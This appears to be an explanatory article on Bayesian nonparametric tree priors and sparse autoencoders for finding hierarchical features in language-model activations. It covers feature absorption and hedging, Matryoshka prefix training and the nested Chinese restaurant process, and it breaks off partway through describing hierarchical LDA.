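# Bayesian nonparametric tree priors for discovering hierarchical features in neural network activations

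## What are hierarchical features, and what is a nonparametric prior?

A Bayesian nonparametric tree prior is a probability distribution over trees that sets no limit on the number of branches or levels. Statisticians developed such priors mainly to sort documents into topics and subtopics. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have a similar problem, because the properties a network represents range from general to specific, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are or which belong under which. Applying these priors to networks combines sparse autoencoders with Bayesian clustering, two subjects that developed largely separately.

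### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, often thousands of them, and this vector is the token's activation. Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated properties. Researchers therefore look for directions instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this token is a punctuation mark", and the usual model of a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the assumption as

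$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. There can be more features than dimensions, a situation that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review at length under the name superposition. The directions then have to overlap, but a suitable decoder can still read the features back if only a few are present at once. All this is an approximation. Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, among them features that spread across several interacting subspaces.

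A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the directions from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of latent values, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up the matching dictionary directions to rebuild the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

In the simplest version $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

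$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|.$$

The squared term measures how badly the SAE reconstructs the activation. The sum, known as the L1 penalty, pushes latents towards zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and gradient descent can't use it. Designers usually also hold each direction at unit length, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking its latent values and lengthening its directions to match. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

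### How a general feature goes missing

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines a feature hierarchy by a one-way implication. A child feature, such as "comma", is present only when its parent, "punctuation mark", is present, but the parent can be present without the child. A coarse-to-fine description of a token starts with the parent and adds children.

The sparsity penalty discourages such a description. Let $p$ be the direction for "punctuation mark" and $c$ the extra direction for "comma", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation at a comma is $p + c$. An SAE with one latent for each direction has to activate both, for an L1 penalty of 2. Suppose instead that the comma latent points along $p + c$ and the punctuation latent is inactive on commas. The reconstruction is still exact, but only one latent is active, with value $\sqrt{2}$, so the L1 penalty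 falls to about 1.41. The punctuation latent still activates on periods and question marks, so it looks like a latent for all punctuation marks even though it now excludes commas. This is called feature absorption.

With enough latents, the SAE can do the same for every kind of punctuation. The result, called feature splitting, is separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, each with a share of $p$ built into its direction, and no general punctuation latent. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* and point out that the language model may use the missing concept. Splitting can also help, as in Barez and colleagues' example of a latent for the word "bank" that divides into "investment bank" and "river bank".

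Chanin and colleagues isolated the cause of absorption in a toy experiment. They gave four features perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, let one fire on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents on the sums of the active features' directions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one of the rare features fire only when the common one did, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The latent for the common feature stopped firing whenever that rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent learned the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two independent features cleanly. Only the dependence between the features had changed, so this is good evidence that hierarchy itself causes absorption.

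The same researchers found this in real models too. In an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, a latent that detects words starting with S does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the first latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the feature. The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, also describes a partial form, in which the general latent still fires, but weakly.

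Larger dictionaries make this problem worse because more latents can specialise. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, its counterpart did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. They also cite Leask and colleagues, who found that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent anything new.

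### The prior hidden in the penalty

Both dictionaries in the comma example reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the choice between them depends only on the penalty. We can use Bayesian statistics to identify the assumption behind that penalty.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, the probability assigned to each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data. Suppose a smudge on a page is either a comma or a semicolon. Commas are ten times as common, but a semicolon is four times as likely to leave a smudge of this shape. The posterior odds are then 10 to 4 in favour of a comma.

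For an SAE the data is an activation $x$ and the hypothesis is a set of latent values $z$. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, work through the translation for a fixed dictionary $D$. They assume that the activation is $Dz$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that the prior probability of a code falls exponentially as its sparsity penalty grows. With the L1 penalty, this gives

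$$p(z \mid x) \propto \underbrace{\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - Dz\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)}_{\text{likelihood}} \; \underbrace{\exp\!\Big(-\beta \sum_j |z_j|\Big)}_{\text{prior}}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the SAE loss, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The code with the lowest loss is therefore the most probable one under the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. This idea is much older than SAEs. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (Damm and Lücke, 2023) describes the same link for classical sparse coding, where the matching prior is the Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero. An SAE adds amortised inference, in which one trained encoder predicts the code for every activation instead of solving for each separately. The predicted code can differ from the one with the lowest loss.

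The independence comes from the sum. L1 penalties add up one term per latent, a property that *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) calls separable, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\exp\!\Big(-\beta \sum_j |z_j|\Big) = \prod_j \exp(-\beta |z_j|).$$

Variables are independent, by definition, when their joint distribution factors into one piece per variable. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, derive the L1 loss from a different starting point, a model in which each embedding is a mixture of topics. They have to assume explicitly that the strengths of different topics are independent given the mixture. Two other Bayesian critiques of SAEs concern independence between tokens or image patches, whereas a tree of features needs dependence between latents on a single token. Lubana, Rager and colleagues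 (2025), in *Priors in Time*, object that the loss treats successive tokens as unrelated, and Mencattini and colleagues make the same objection about neighbouring patches of an image.

A prior that treats latents as independent underestimates how often a parent and child are active together. Suppose latents are either on or off, 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and 4% are commas. Under independence, the "comma" and "punctuation mark" latents should both be on for 0.4% of tokens, but the true figure is 4%, ten times as high. Independence also predicts "comma" without "punctuation mark" on 3.6% of tokens, which should never happen because every comma is a punctuation mark. An absorbed pair of latents produces exactly this pattern. A prior with a parent constraint, under which a feature can be active only if its parent in the tree is, would rule the pattern out as long as the tree had put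 "comma" under "punctuation mark".

In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest latents, latents do depend on one another, because each active latent takes one of the $k$ places. But a parent and child take two places, just as two unrelated features would, so the incentive to merge them remains.

The developers of sparse coding knew that assuming independent coefficients was inaccurate. In *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior*, Olshausen and Millman fitted a prior with this assumption to patches of natural images, then remarked that "there are certainly statistical dependencies among the coefficients".

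### Priors of open-ended size

Replacing the independent prior with a tree means that the tree's size must be chosen somehow. In a parametric model, the analyst fixes the size before seeing the data, for example by asking for exactly 20 clusters. In a nonparametric model, the structure can grow as data arrives. Blei, Griffiths and Jordan (2007) acknowledge in *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* that the name is misleading, since a nonparametric model can have many parameters as long as their number can increase. A Bayesian nonparametric prior spreads probability over structures of every size, and the posterior concentrates on the sizes that explain the data well.

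The simplest example is a prior over clusterings called the Chinese restaurant process (CRP). Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, and each table is a cluster. The first customer takes the first table. Customer $n$ then chooses with probabilities

$$P(\text{table } i) = \frac{n_i}{\gamma + n - 1}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + n - 1},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of people already at table $i$ and $\gamma$ is a positive number that controls how readily new tables open.

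In this example, $\gamma = 1$ and the customers are five tokens: comma, comma, period, comma, question mark. The table below shows one possible seating, in which each kind of mark gets its own restaurant table.

| Customer | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, comma | opens table A | 1 |
| 2, comma | joins A (one person there) | 1/2 |
| 3, period | opens table B | 1/3 |
| 4, comma | joins A (two people there) | 2/4 |
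| 5, question mark | opens table C | 1/5 |

The product is 1/60. If the same tokens arrive in another order, such as comma, period, question mark, comma, comma, the factors become 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the product is still 1/60. Order never affects the probability of a clustering, so a model can treat the data as an unordered collection. The CRP doesn't use any information about what the tokens are. To make a clustering model, the analyst gives each table parameters, such as a typical activation, and assumes that each customer's data is generated from its table's parameters. Inference works in the opposite direction, using the data to compute a posterior over seatings.

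Customers are more likely to join large tables, and new tables open ever more rarely. With $\gamma = 1$, the expected number of tables is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, with one term per customer, which is about 2.3 for five customers and about 14 for a million. With $\gamma = 10$, a million customers occupy about 116 tables on average. The analyst therefore no longer picks the number of clusters, but still influences how many to expect by picking $\gamma$ or a prior for it.

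A second construction, stick-breaking, gives the same clustering by deciding the sizes of all the clusters at the start. Take a stick of length 1. Break off a random fraction $V_1$, then a random fraction $V_2$ of what remains, and carry on forever. Piece $i$ has length

$$\theta_i = V_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - V_j), \qquad V_i \sim \text{Beta}(1, \gamma).$$

For $\gamma = 1$, each fraction is uniform between 0 and 1. If the first three fractions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, the pieces have lengths 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, leaving 0.15 of the stick for the remaining pieces. Each customer then independently picks a piece with probability equal to its length, and customers who pick the same piece form a cluster. Blei and colleagues state the general result that these clusters have the same distribution as those of the CRP.

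To check stick-breaking against the CRP, let $s$ be the probability that two customers pick the same piece when $\gamma = 1$. Both land on the first piece with probability $E[V_1^2] = 1/3$. Both land beyond it with probability $E[(1-V_1)^2] = 1/3$, and they then pick the same piece with probability $s$, because the remainder is broken in the same way. So $s = 1/3 + s/3$, which gives $s = 1/2$, the probability that the second customer joins the first in the CRP. Attaching an independent random parameter to each piece turns the weights into a draw from the Dirichlet process, the standard nonparametric prior for clustering. Stick-breaking also suits computation, because one can stop after a fixed number of breaks and treat the remainder as a single piece, which is called truncation.

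A CRP gives a flat clustering in which each token sits at one table, so a comma can belong to "comma" or "punctuation mark" but not both. Blei and colleagues nest restaurants to form a tree, while the Indian buffet process lets one item have several features.

### Three uses of the word "hierarchical"

Statisticians use "hierarchical" for at least three kinds of model, only one of which relates general features to specific ones. The topic trees of Blei and colleagues are of this kind. Abstract topics are near the root and concrete ones near the leaves, so "punctuation mark" would be above "comma".

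Yee Whye Teh, Jordan, Matthew Beal and Blei designed the hierarchical Dirichlet process for data that comes in groups. Each group has its own cluster weights, but all the groups share one set of clusters. Applied to tokens from novels, legal contracts and computer code, the model could find the same comma cluster in all three, at different frequencies. "Hierarchical" refers to how the groups share parameters. The clusters themselves don't form a tree, and none is more general than another.

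In other work, "hierarchical" means having stacked layers of hidden variables. Lewicki uses it this way for a model of natural images that doesn't assume the coefficients are independent and adapts their joint distribution to how their variances change together. The upper layer in such a model can capture abstract properties such as texture or scale, but an upper variable need not be a parent whose presence is implied by its children, as punctuation is implied by a comma.

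The first kind of hierarchy, a tree in which the child implies the parent, suits SAE features. Matryoshka training, the most widely used way to encourage such a tree, makes the first $m$ latents of an ordered dictionary reconstruct the activation on their own. Someone has to choose the values of $m$ or the distribution they come from. A prior over trees could replace that choice with a posterior. But someone would still have to choose other settings, such as $\gamma$, the computation would be much harder, and the data might not distinguish one tree from another.

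## What does prefix sampling do, and which of its choices are arbitrary?

A Matryoshka SAE is an ordinary SAE whose loss has an extra term for each of several prefixes (opening stretches) of its dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues named it after Russian nesting dolls because each prefix contains all the shorter ones. Replacing the hand-chosen prefix lengths with a prior over trees is worthwhile only if those lengths affect what the SAE learns.

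### The nested loss

Training keeps the latents in order and uses a set $M$ of prefix lengths, the longest of which covers the whole dictionary. For each length $m$, the decoder adds up only the first $m$ latents to get a reconstruction $\hat{x}_m$. The loss sums the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2.$$

SAEs with an L1 penalty add that penalty for each prefix too, and most versions include a small extra loss term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

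With eight latents and prefixes of 2, 4 and 8, the first two latents are used in all three reconstructions, the next two in two, and the last four in one. The reconstruction from the shortest prefix uses only the first two latents. A latent for "punctuation mark" lowers its error on many more tokens than a latent for "semicolon" would, so general features tend to come first.

The short prefix also discourages absorption. The example here again uses the perpendicular directions $p$ for "punctuation mark" and $c$ for "comma", with prefixes of one and two latents. If the first latent points along $p$ and fires on commas, the one-latent reconstruction misses only $c$, a squared error of 1. If the second latent has absorbed commas and the first does not fire on them, the one-latent reconstruction misses all of $p + c$, a squared error of 2. With the L1 penalty counted for both prefixes, the total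 loss on a comma is $1 + 3\lambda$ without absorption and $2 + 1.41\lambda$ with it. Absorption therefore increases the loss for any $\lambda$ below about 0.63, whereas in an ordinary SAE it reduces the loss at every positive $\lambda$.

### A toy tree and a language model

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known tree. The tree had an always-present root and 20 other features, each of which could appear only when its parent did. Every input was the sum of the active features' directions in a 20-dimensional space, with about 1.23 features active on average. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. For the Matryoshka SAE, they used ten prefixes per batch, always including the full dictionary, and drew the lengths from a truncated Pareto distribution with parameter 0.5. This distribution produces mostly short prefixes, with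 about 64% of draws below 4 in its continuous form between 1 and 20.

In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing whenever a child was active. In the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing, and the learned directions closely matched the true ones but still contained small components of other features.

The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B. The SAE had 65,536 latents and five prefixes, of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, and it trained on activations from 500 million tokens. The baseline was BatchTopK, an SAE that keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch, so that the number of active latents can vary from token to token while the average stays fixed. At an average of 40 active latents, the results were:

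| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first-letter feature | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

That is a large drop in absorption for a small loss in reconstruction. The language model also predicted text about as well with either SAE's reconstructions, at least when more latents were active. Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer. But on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know many of the true features, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

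Bussmann and colleagues fixed the five prefix lengths in advance for the Gemma run because fixed lengths scored slightly better than random ones. The toy experiment used random lengths, and "prefix sampling" strictly describes only that variant.

### The free choices

A designer has to choose how many prefixes to use, how long they are or what distribution they come from, and how much weight each one gets. Mathematically these are all a single choice. Whatever the scheme, the expected loss has the form

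$$\sum_{m=1}^{K} w(m)\,\mathcal{L}_m,$$

where $K$ is the dictionary size, $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the loss of the first $m$ latents and $w(m)$ is a non-negative weight. Fixed prefixes put a weight of 1 on a few lengths and 0 on the rest. Random prefixes spread the weight according to how often each length comes up. Latent $j$ takes part in every prefix of length $j$ or more, so its total weight is $W(j) = \sum_{m \geq j} w(m)$. In the main Gemma run, $W$ is 5 for the first 2,048 latents and falls in steps to 1 for the last 34,816.

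These steps affect how often latents fire. In another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents, Bussmann and colleagues found that about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average token came from the first 2,304. That group, whose boundary a designer had picked by hand, made up 6% of the dictionary but about two thirds of the active latents.

They also varied the design directly, training each version on 200 million tokens. The versions below had about 65,000 latents, except the random one, which had about 16,000.

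| Choice | Main design | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prefixes | 5, shortest 2,048 | 3, shortest 8,192 | Better language-model loss, more absorption |
| Number of prefixes | 5, shortest 2,048 | 10, shortest 384 | Slightly less absorption, much worse language-model loss and interpretability scores |
| Weights | Equal | Proportional to the latents each prefix adds | Language-model loss similar to BatchTopK, more absorption |
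| Gradients | Longer prefixes also train early latents | Each block trains only on its own prefix | Less absorption when few latents are active, worse on several other measures |
| Lengths | Fixed | Random, truncated Pareto | Similar, slightly worse on two measures |

The first two rows don't isolate the effect of the number of prefixes, because the length of the shortest prefix also differs between them. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number is not critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

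The order of latents within a block is also arbitrary. Swapping two latents that both lie between the 2,048 and 6,144 boundaries changes none of the five reconstructions. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B from several random starting points, matched similar latents between runs and computed the rank correlation of their positions. With fixed prefixes, the correlation was close to zero over the first 128 latents, which formed the first block, and then rose to about 0.5. Their ordered SAE, which gives every latent its own prefix, reached a correlation of almost 0.8.

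One can sort the latents of an ordinary SAE by importance after training because, as *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, shuffling them leaves the SAE's output unchanged. But sorting does not change what any latent responds to, so a punctuation latent that does not activate on commas still won't after sorting. Matryoshka SAEs avoid this problem because their training includes the short prefixes.

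### How much does the distribution matter?

The most direct evidence comes from comparing fixed and random prefix lengths. Bussmann and colleagues tried three, five and ten random prefixes, and these versions scored close to the fixed ones, doing slightly worse on sparse probing and on removing spurious correlations. On these benchmarks, then, the choice between reasonable fixed and random schemes makes little difference.

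This evidence is weaker than it may seem. It compares two hand-chosen schemes, so it can't show how far either is from the best one. The SAEs had about 16,000 latents, and the same researchers found that differences between designs grow with dictionary size. They also caution that their benchmarks may not capture every relevant aspect of feature quality. None of the benchmarks tests whether "comma" sits under "punctuation mark".

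A similar result comes from normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that assign a probability to each input. Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, trained one on small images of clothing while randomly truncating its hidden variables. Changing the parameter of the truncation distribution had a limited effect on reconstruction, while changing the weight of the truncation loss had a larger one. They tried only a few values.

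The distribution also determines how much training the later latents get. The ordered SAE performs well early in its dictionary, but its later latents match less consistently between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs. When Wang and colleagues started two ordered SAEs from the same random seed and trained them on different datasets, the latents' positions agreed almost perfectly. They suspect this is partly because the later latents barely moved from their starting values. A scheme that rarely includes late latents can therefore look stable simply because it leaves much of the dictionary undertrained.

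### Nested dropout, where the distribution doesn't matter

Random prefixes predate SAEs. Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014), in *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, trained autoencoders by drawing a length $b$ for each example and setting all hidden units after the first $b$ to zero. They used a geometric distribution,

$$P(b) = \rho^{\,b-1}(1-\rho),$$

under which each extra unit survives with the same probability $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.9$ and 100 units, a draw exceeds 50 only about 0.5% of the time. To train the later units at all, they froze early units one by one as these converged.

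They also proved a theorem about the simplest case. Suppose the encoder and decoder are linear, there are no more hidden units than input dimensions, and the decoder's directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Then nested dropout has a unique best solution, the principal components of the data in order. The first principal component is the direction along which the data varies most, the second is the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds only the space that these directions span. (If two components have equal variance, no method based on variance can separate them, as Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) explain in *σ-PCA*.)

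The theorem holds for any distribution that gives every length a positive probability, because the best one-dimensional summary of the data lies inside the best two-dimensional one, which lies inside the best three-dimensional one, and so on. The principal components therefore minimize the error of every truncation at once, regardless of how the distribution weights the truncations.

Sparse dictionaries lack this property. They usually have more latents than dimensions, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. More importantly, the best small dictionary isn't necessarily part of the best large one.

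### Why the parent latent picks up its children

Suppose one punctuation mark in five is a comma, with activation $p + c$, and all the others have activation $p$. With two latents, the natural dictionary is $p$ and $c$. With only one latent, the obvious choice is $p$, which reconstructs every other mark perfectly and misses $c$ on commas, for an average squared error of 0.2. But now tilt the latent from $p$ towards $c$ by an angle $\theta$. The error becomes

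$$0.8\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta),$$

where the first term comes from the other marks and the second from commas. It is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 1/2$, at about 13 degrees. The latent then points along $p + 0.24c$ and the error falls to 0.153. A latent that is slightly wrong on every mark beats one that is exactly right on four fifths of them.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found this in trained SAEs and named it feature hedging. In one experiment, they trained an SAE with a single latent on data where a child feature appeared on 20% of its parent's inputs. The latent's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent, close to the 0.24 above. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, because the child appears only when the parent does, so adding its direction doesn't make the latent fire more often.

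This is a problem for Matryoshka SAEs because a short prefix is a narrow SAE. The size of the problem depends on the weights. Give the one-latent prefix weight $w$ and the two-latent prefix weight 1, leave out the sparsity penalty, and let the second latent supply whatever commas still lack. The loss is

$$w\left[0.8\sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1-\sin 2\theta)\right] + 0.8\sin^2\theta,$$

and its minimum is at $\tan 2\theta = \dfrac{w}{2(1+w)}$. The parent latent points along $p + 0.05c$ when $w = 1/4$, along $p + 0.12c$ when $w = 1$, and approaches $p + 0.24c$ as $w$ grows. Here the weights do change the answer, and every positive weight leaves some of the child in the parent.

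This calculation appears to conflict with a theorem by Wang and colleagues, which states that, under certain conditions on the dictionary and sparsity, a loss covering every prefix recovers the true directions exactly, ordered by how often they occur. The comma data seems to meet those conditions, yet the best first latent is a blend. The proof assumes that a non-zero matrix of errors multiplied by a non-zero vector of latent values can't give zero, which is false in general. Their experiments on artificial data do support the ordered SAE, whose directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the true ones, against about 0.5 for Matryoshka SAEs, but that data contained no parent and child features.

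Hedging also occurs in language models. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, continued training and measured how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new ones, beyond what chance would produce. An old latent that included part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it stayed above zero even with 65,536. The shortest prefix in the main Matryoshka run had 2,048 latents, which is within the range where the shift was larger.

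Matryoshka training therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues proposed balancing the two errors, because absorption makes the parent's encoder respond negatively to the child's direction and hedging makes it respond positively. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the one-latent prefix made the two effects nearly cancel, and the SAE learned almost perfect features.

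They then trained SAEs with five prefixes on Gemma 2 2B, ten for each setting. Each prefix's weight was a constant factor times that of the next longer prefix. A factor of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix 32% of the longest one's weight, beat equal weights on feature splitting, sparse probing and a test of isolating single concepts, while absorption stayed low. But larger factors did better at removing spurious correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had found that reducing the weight of short prefixes made results worse, but their reduction may have been too large. If they used their five standard blocks, the shortest prefix got only 6% of the longest one's weight.

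The developers of Matryoshka SAEs accept that mixing happens. One of them included every possible prefix in every batch of the toy experiment, and the mixing remained. They suggest that a better prefix distribution might reduce it but probably would not remove it, and they question whether mixing is always a mistake. If a parent has two children, each present on 40% of its inputs, the activations form three clusters, two of which contain a child's direction. A latent that represents membership in any of the three clusters would reasonably point somewhere between them. The critics answer that an SAE should recover the true features at least in toy problems where those features are known.

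Which side is right depends on how the latent is used. The blended latent $p + 0.24c$ is a good detector because it still fires on every punctuation mark, at about 1.20 on commas and 0.97 on other marks. But anyone who uses its direction to add "punctuation mark" to an activation also adds a little "comma". The mixing may also be milder in real models, where a child often accounts for a smaller share of its parent's inputs. In the one-latent case, a rare child's coefficient in the blend roughly equals that share.

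### Learning the distribution from data

Since the weights matter, they could be learned, but the objective would have to penalize long prefixes. Longer prefixes generally reconstruct better, so minimizing reconstruction error alone would put all the probability on the full dictionary, which is an ordinary SAE.

Cui, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Nested Dropout*, use a prior for this. They object that nested dropout fixes the importance of each unit by hand, and they replace its single survival probability with a separate one for each unit. The first unit always stays. If unit $i-1$ stays, unit $i$ stays with probability $\pi_i$, and once a unit drops out, so do all later ones. The probability of keeping exactly the first $i$ units is

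$$P(b = i) = (1 - \pi_{i+1}) \prod_{k=2}^{i} \pi_k,$$

which has the same form as stick-breaking, with $1 - \pi_{i+1}$ as the fraction broken off at step $i$. The geometric distribution is the special case where all the $\pi$ values are equal.

Gradients can't pass through an all-or-nothing cutoff, so Cui and colleagues approximate it with a smooth slope from 1 down to 0. A temperature setting controls the slope's steepness. They learn the cutoff's position together with the network's weights by maximizing how well the model fits the data, minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The learned distributions differed between layers of the same network, which a single hand-set distribution would not allow.

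They tested the method on image classifiers that can shrink to fit smaller devices, on image generators, and on a network that marks regions in images. In classification, it gave better accuracy and better-calibrated confidence than ordinary nested dropout. None of these models was an SAE or had a dictionary of sparse features with parents and children. The method also doesn't fully remove the hand-made choice, because someone still has to set the prior. Chanin and colleagues suggest a related idea for SAEs, learning a separate balance for each latent, but leave it to future work.

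Rippel and colleagues had already noticed the link to nonparametric models. They remarked that a truncation distribution over infinitely many units could still have a finite average, so one could train a model with no fixed size. This would let the data influence how many latents the SAE uses, but the latents would still form a list.

### An ordering is not a tree

Even a perfectly learned list doesn't determine which latent is the parent of which. Suppose the first three latents are "punctuation mark", "personal name" and "comma". The loss is the same whether "comma" belongs under "punctuation mark", under "personal name" or under neither. If the only rule is that a parent comes before its children, the first latent can attach only to the root, the second to the root or the first latent, and so on, so a list of $n$ latents is compatible with $n!$ trees. The 20 latents of the toy experiment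 allow about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees.

Researchers can look for a latent's parents after training. To draw trees, Bussmann and colleagues compared latents across the SAEs of increasing size that they had trained on the children's-story model. They linked a latent to a broader one if the similarity between their activations, on tokens where the narrower latent fired, scored above 0.6. Many latents had several parents above this threshold, so the result was often not a tree. For display, they kept only each latent's strongest link to a parent. They also chose the threshold and this rule by hand, outside training.

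The list itself also varies between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained Matryoshka SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B in seven successive rounds. After each round, they selected the latents that mattered most for the model's next-token predictions from those in the shortest reconstruction, froze the selected latents' encoder directions, and retrained everything else. Only 197 latents were in both of the last two selections, even though freezing gave earlier choices an advantage. Some of the others may have dropped out because a new latent served the same function. Still, a latent's position near the front of the dictionary is weak evidence that it is a general feature of the model.

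Some SAEs have parent links built into their architecture, but a Matryoshka SAE has none. Its loss trains early latents to be useful on their own, and a "comma" latent can fire without the "punctuation mark" latent with no direct penalty beyond the reconstruction error. A tree prior would have to add both the links and a probability for each way of arranging them.

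## How does the nested Chinese restaurant process learn a tree of topics?

The nested Chinese restaurant process (nCRP) is a prior that supplies both the parent links and their probabilities. *Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, 2003) introduced it to learn trees of topics from documents. Each document follows a single path down the tree, which keeps the computation manageable but fits neural network activations badly.

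### A restaurant at every node

In the ordinary CRP, a customer picks one table and stays there. In the nested version, each table has a card naming another restaurant, which also has infinitely many tables with cards. No two cards name the same restaurant, so the restaurants form an infinite tree. A customer picks a table in the root restaurant on the first evening, goes to the restaurant named on that table's card the next evening, picks a table there, and so on. The restaurants the customer visits form a path down the tree from the root.

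Suppose $n_v$ earlier paths have passed through node $v$, and $n_{vk}$ of them went on to its child $k$. The next path to reach $v$ continues with probabilities

$$P(\text{child } k) = \frac{n_{vk}}{\gamma + n_v}, \qquad P(\text{new child}) = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + n_v}.$$

This is the CRP rule, applied at each node to the paths that reached it.

Take a three-level tree, $\gamma = 0.5$ and four documents. Three went from the root to a node we can label "sport", two of them continuing to "football" and one to "tennis". The fourth went to "medicine" and then "surgery". A fifth document has six possible paths:

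| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| sport, football | 3/4.5 × 2/3.5 | 0.38 |
| sport, tennis | 3/4.5 × 1/3.5 | 0.19 |
| sport, new node | 3/4.5 × 0.5/3.5 | 0.10 |
| medicine, surgery | 1/4.5 × 1/1.5 | 0.15 |
| medicine, new node | 1/4.5 × 0.5/1.5 | 0.07 |
| new node, new node | 0.5/4.5 × 1 | 0.11 |

Three of these paths end at existing leaves. The other three branch off at an existing inner node (the root, "sport" or "medicine"). A document that reaches a node that few others have passed through is more likely to start a new child there. The chance of a new child is 1/3 under "medicine" and only 1/7 under "sport", and it does not depend on the labels.

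As with the CRP, the order in which documents arrive doesn't change the overall probability. If the four documents arrive in the order football, football, tennis, surgery, the factors are 1, 0.444, 0.16 and 0.143. In the order surgery, football, tennis, football, they are 1, 0.333, 0.133 and 0.229. Both products are about 0.0102. An algorithm can therefore take any document out of the tree and put it back as if it had arrived last.

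### From paths to documents

A prior over paths becomes a model of text once each node has something to say about words. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the standard flat topic model, treats a topic as a probability distribution over the vocabulary and a document as a mixture of topics. Hierarchical LDA (hLDA) puts one topic at each node of the tree and restricts each document to the topics on its path. It assumes that documents arise as follows:

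1. For every node $k$, draw a topic $\beta_k$ from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\eta$. (A Dirichlet distribution generates lists of proportions that add up to 1.)
2. For every document $d$, draw a path $c_d$ from the nCRP with concentration $\gamma$.
3. Draw the document's level weights $\theta_d$ by stick-breaking, with each fraction $V_i \sim \text{Beta}(m\pi, (1-m)\pi)$.
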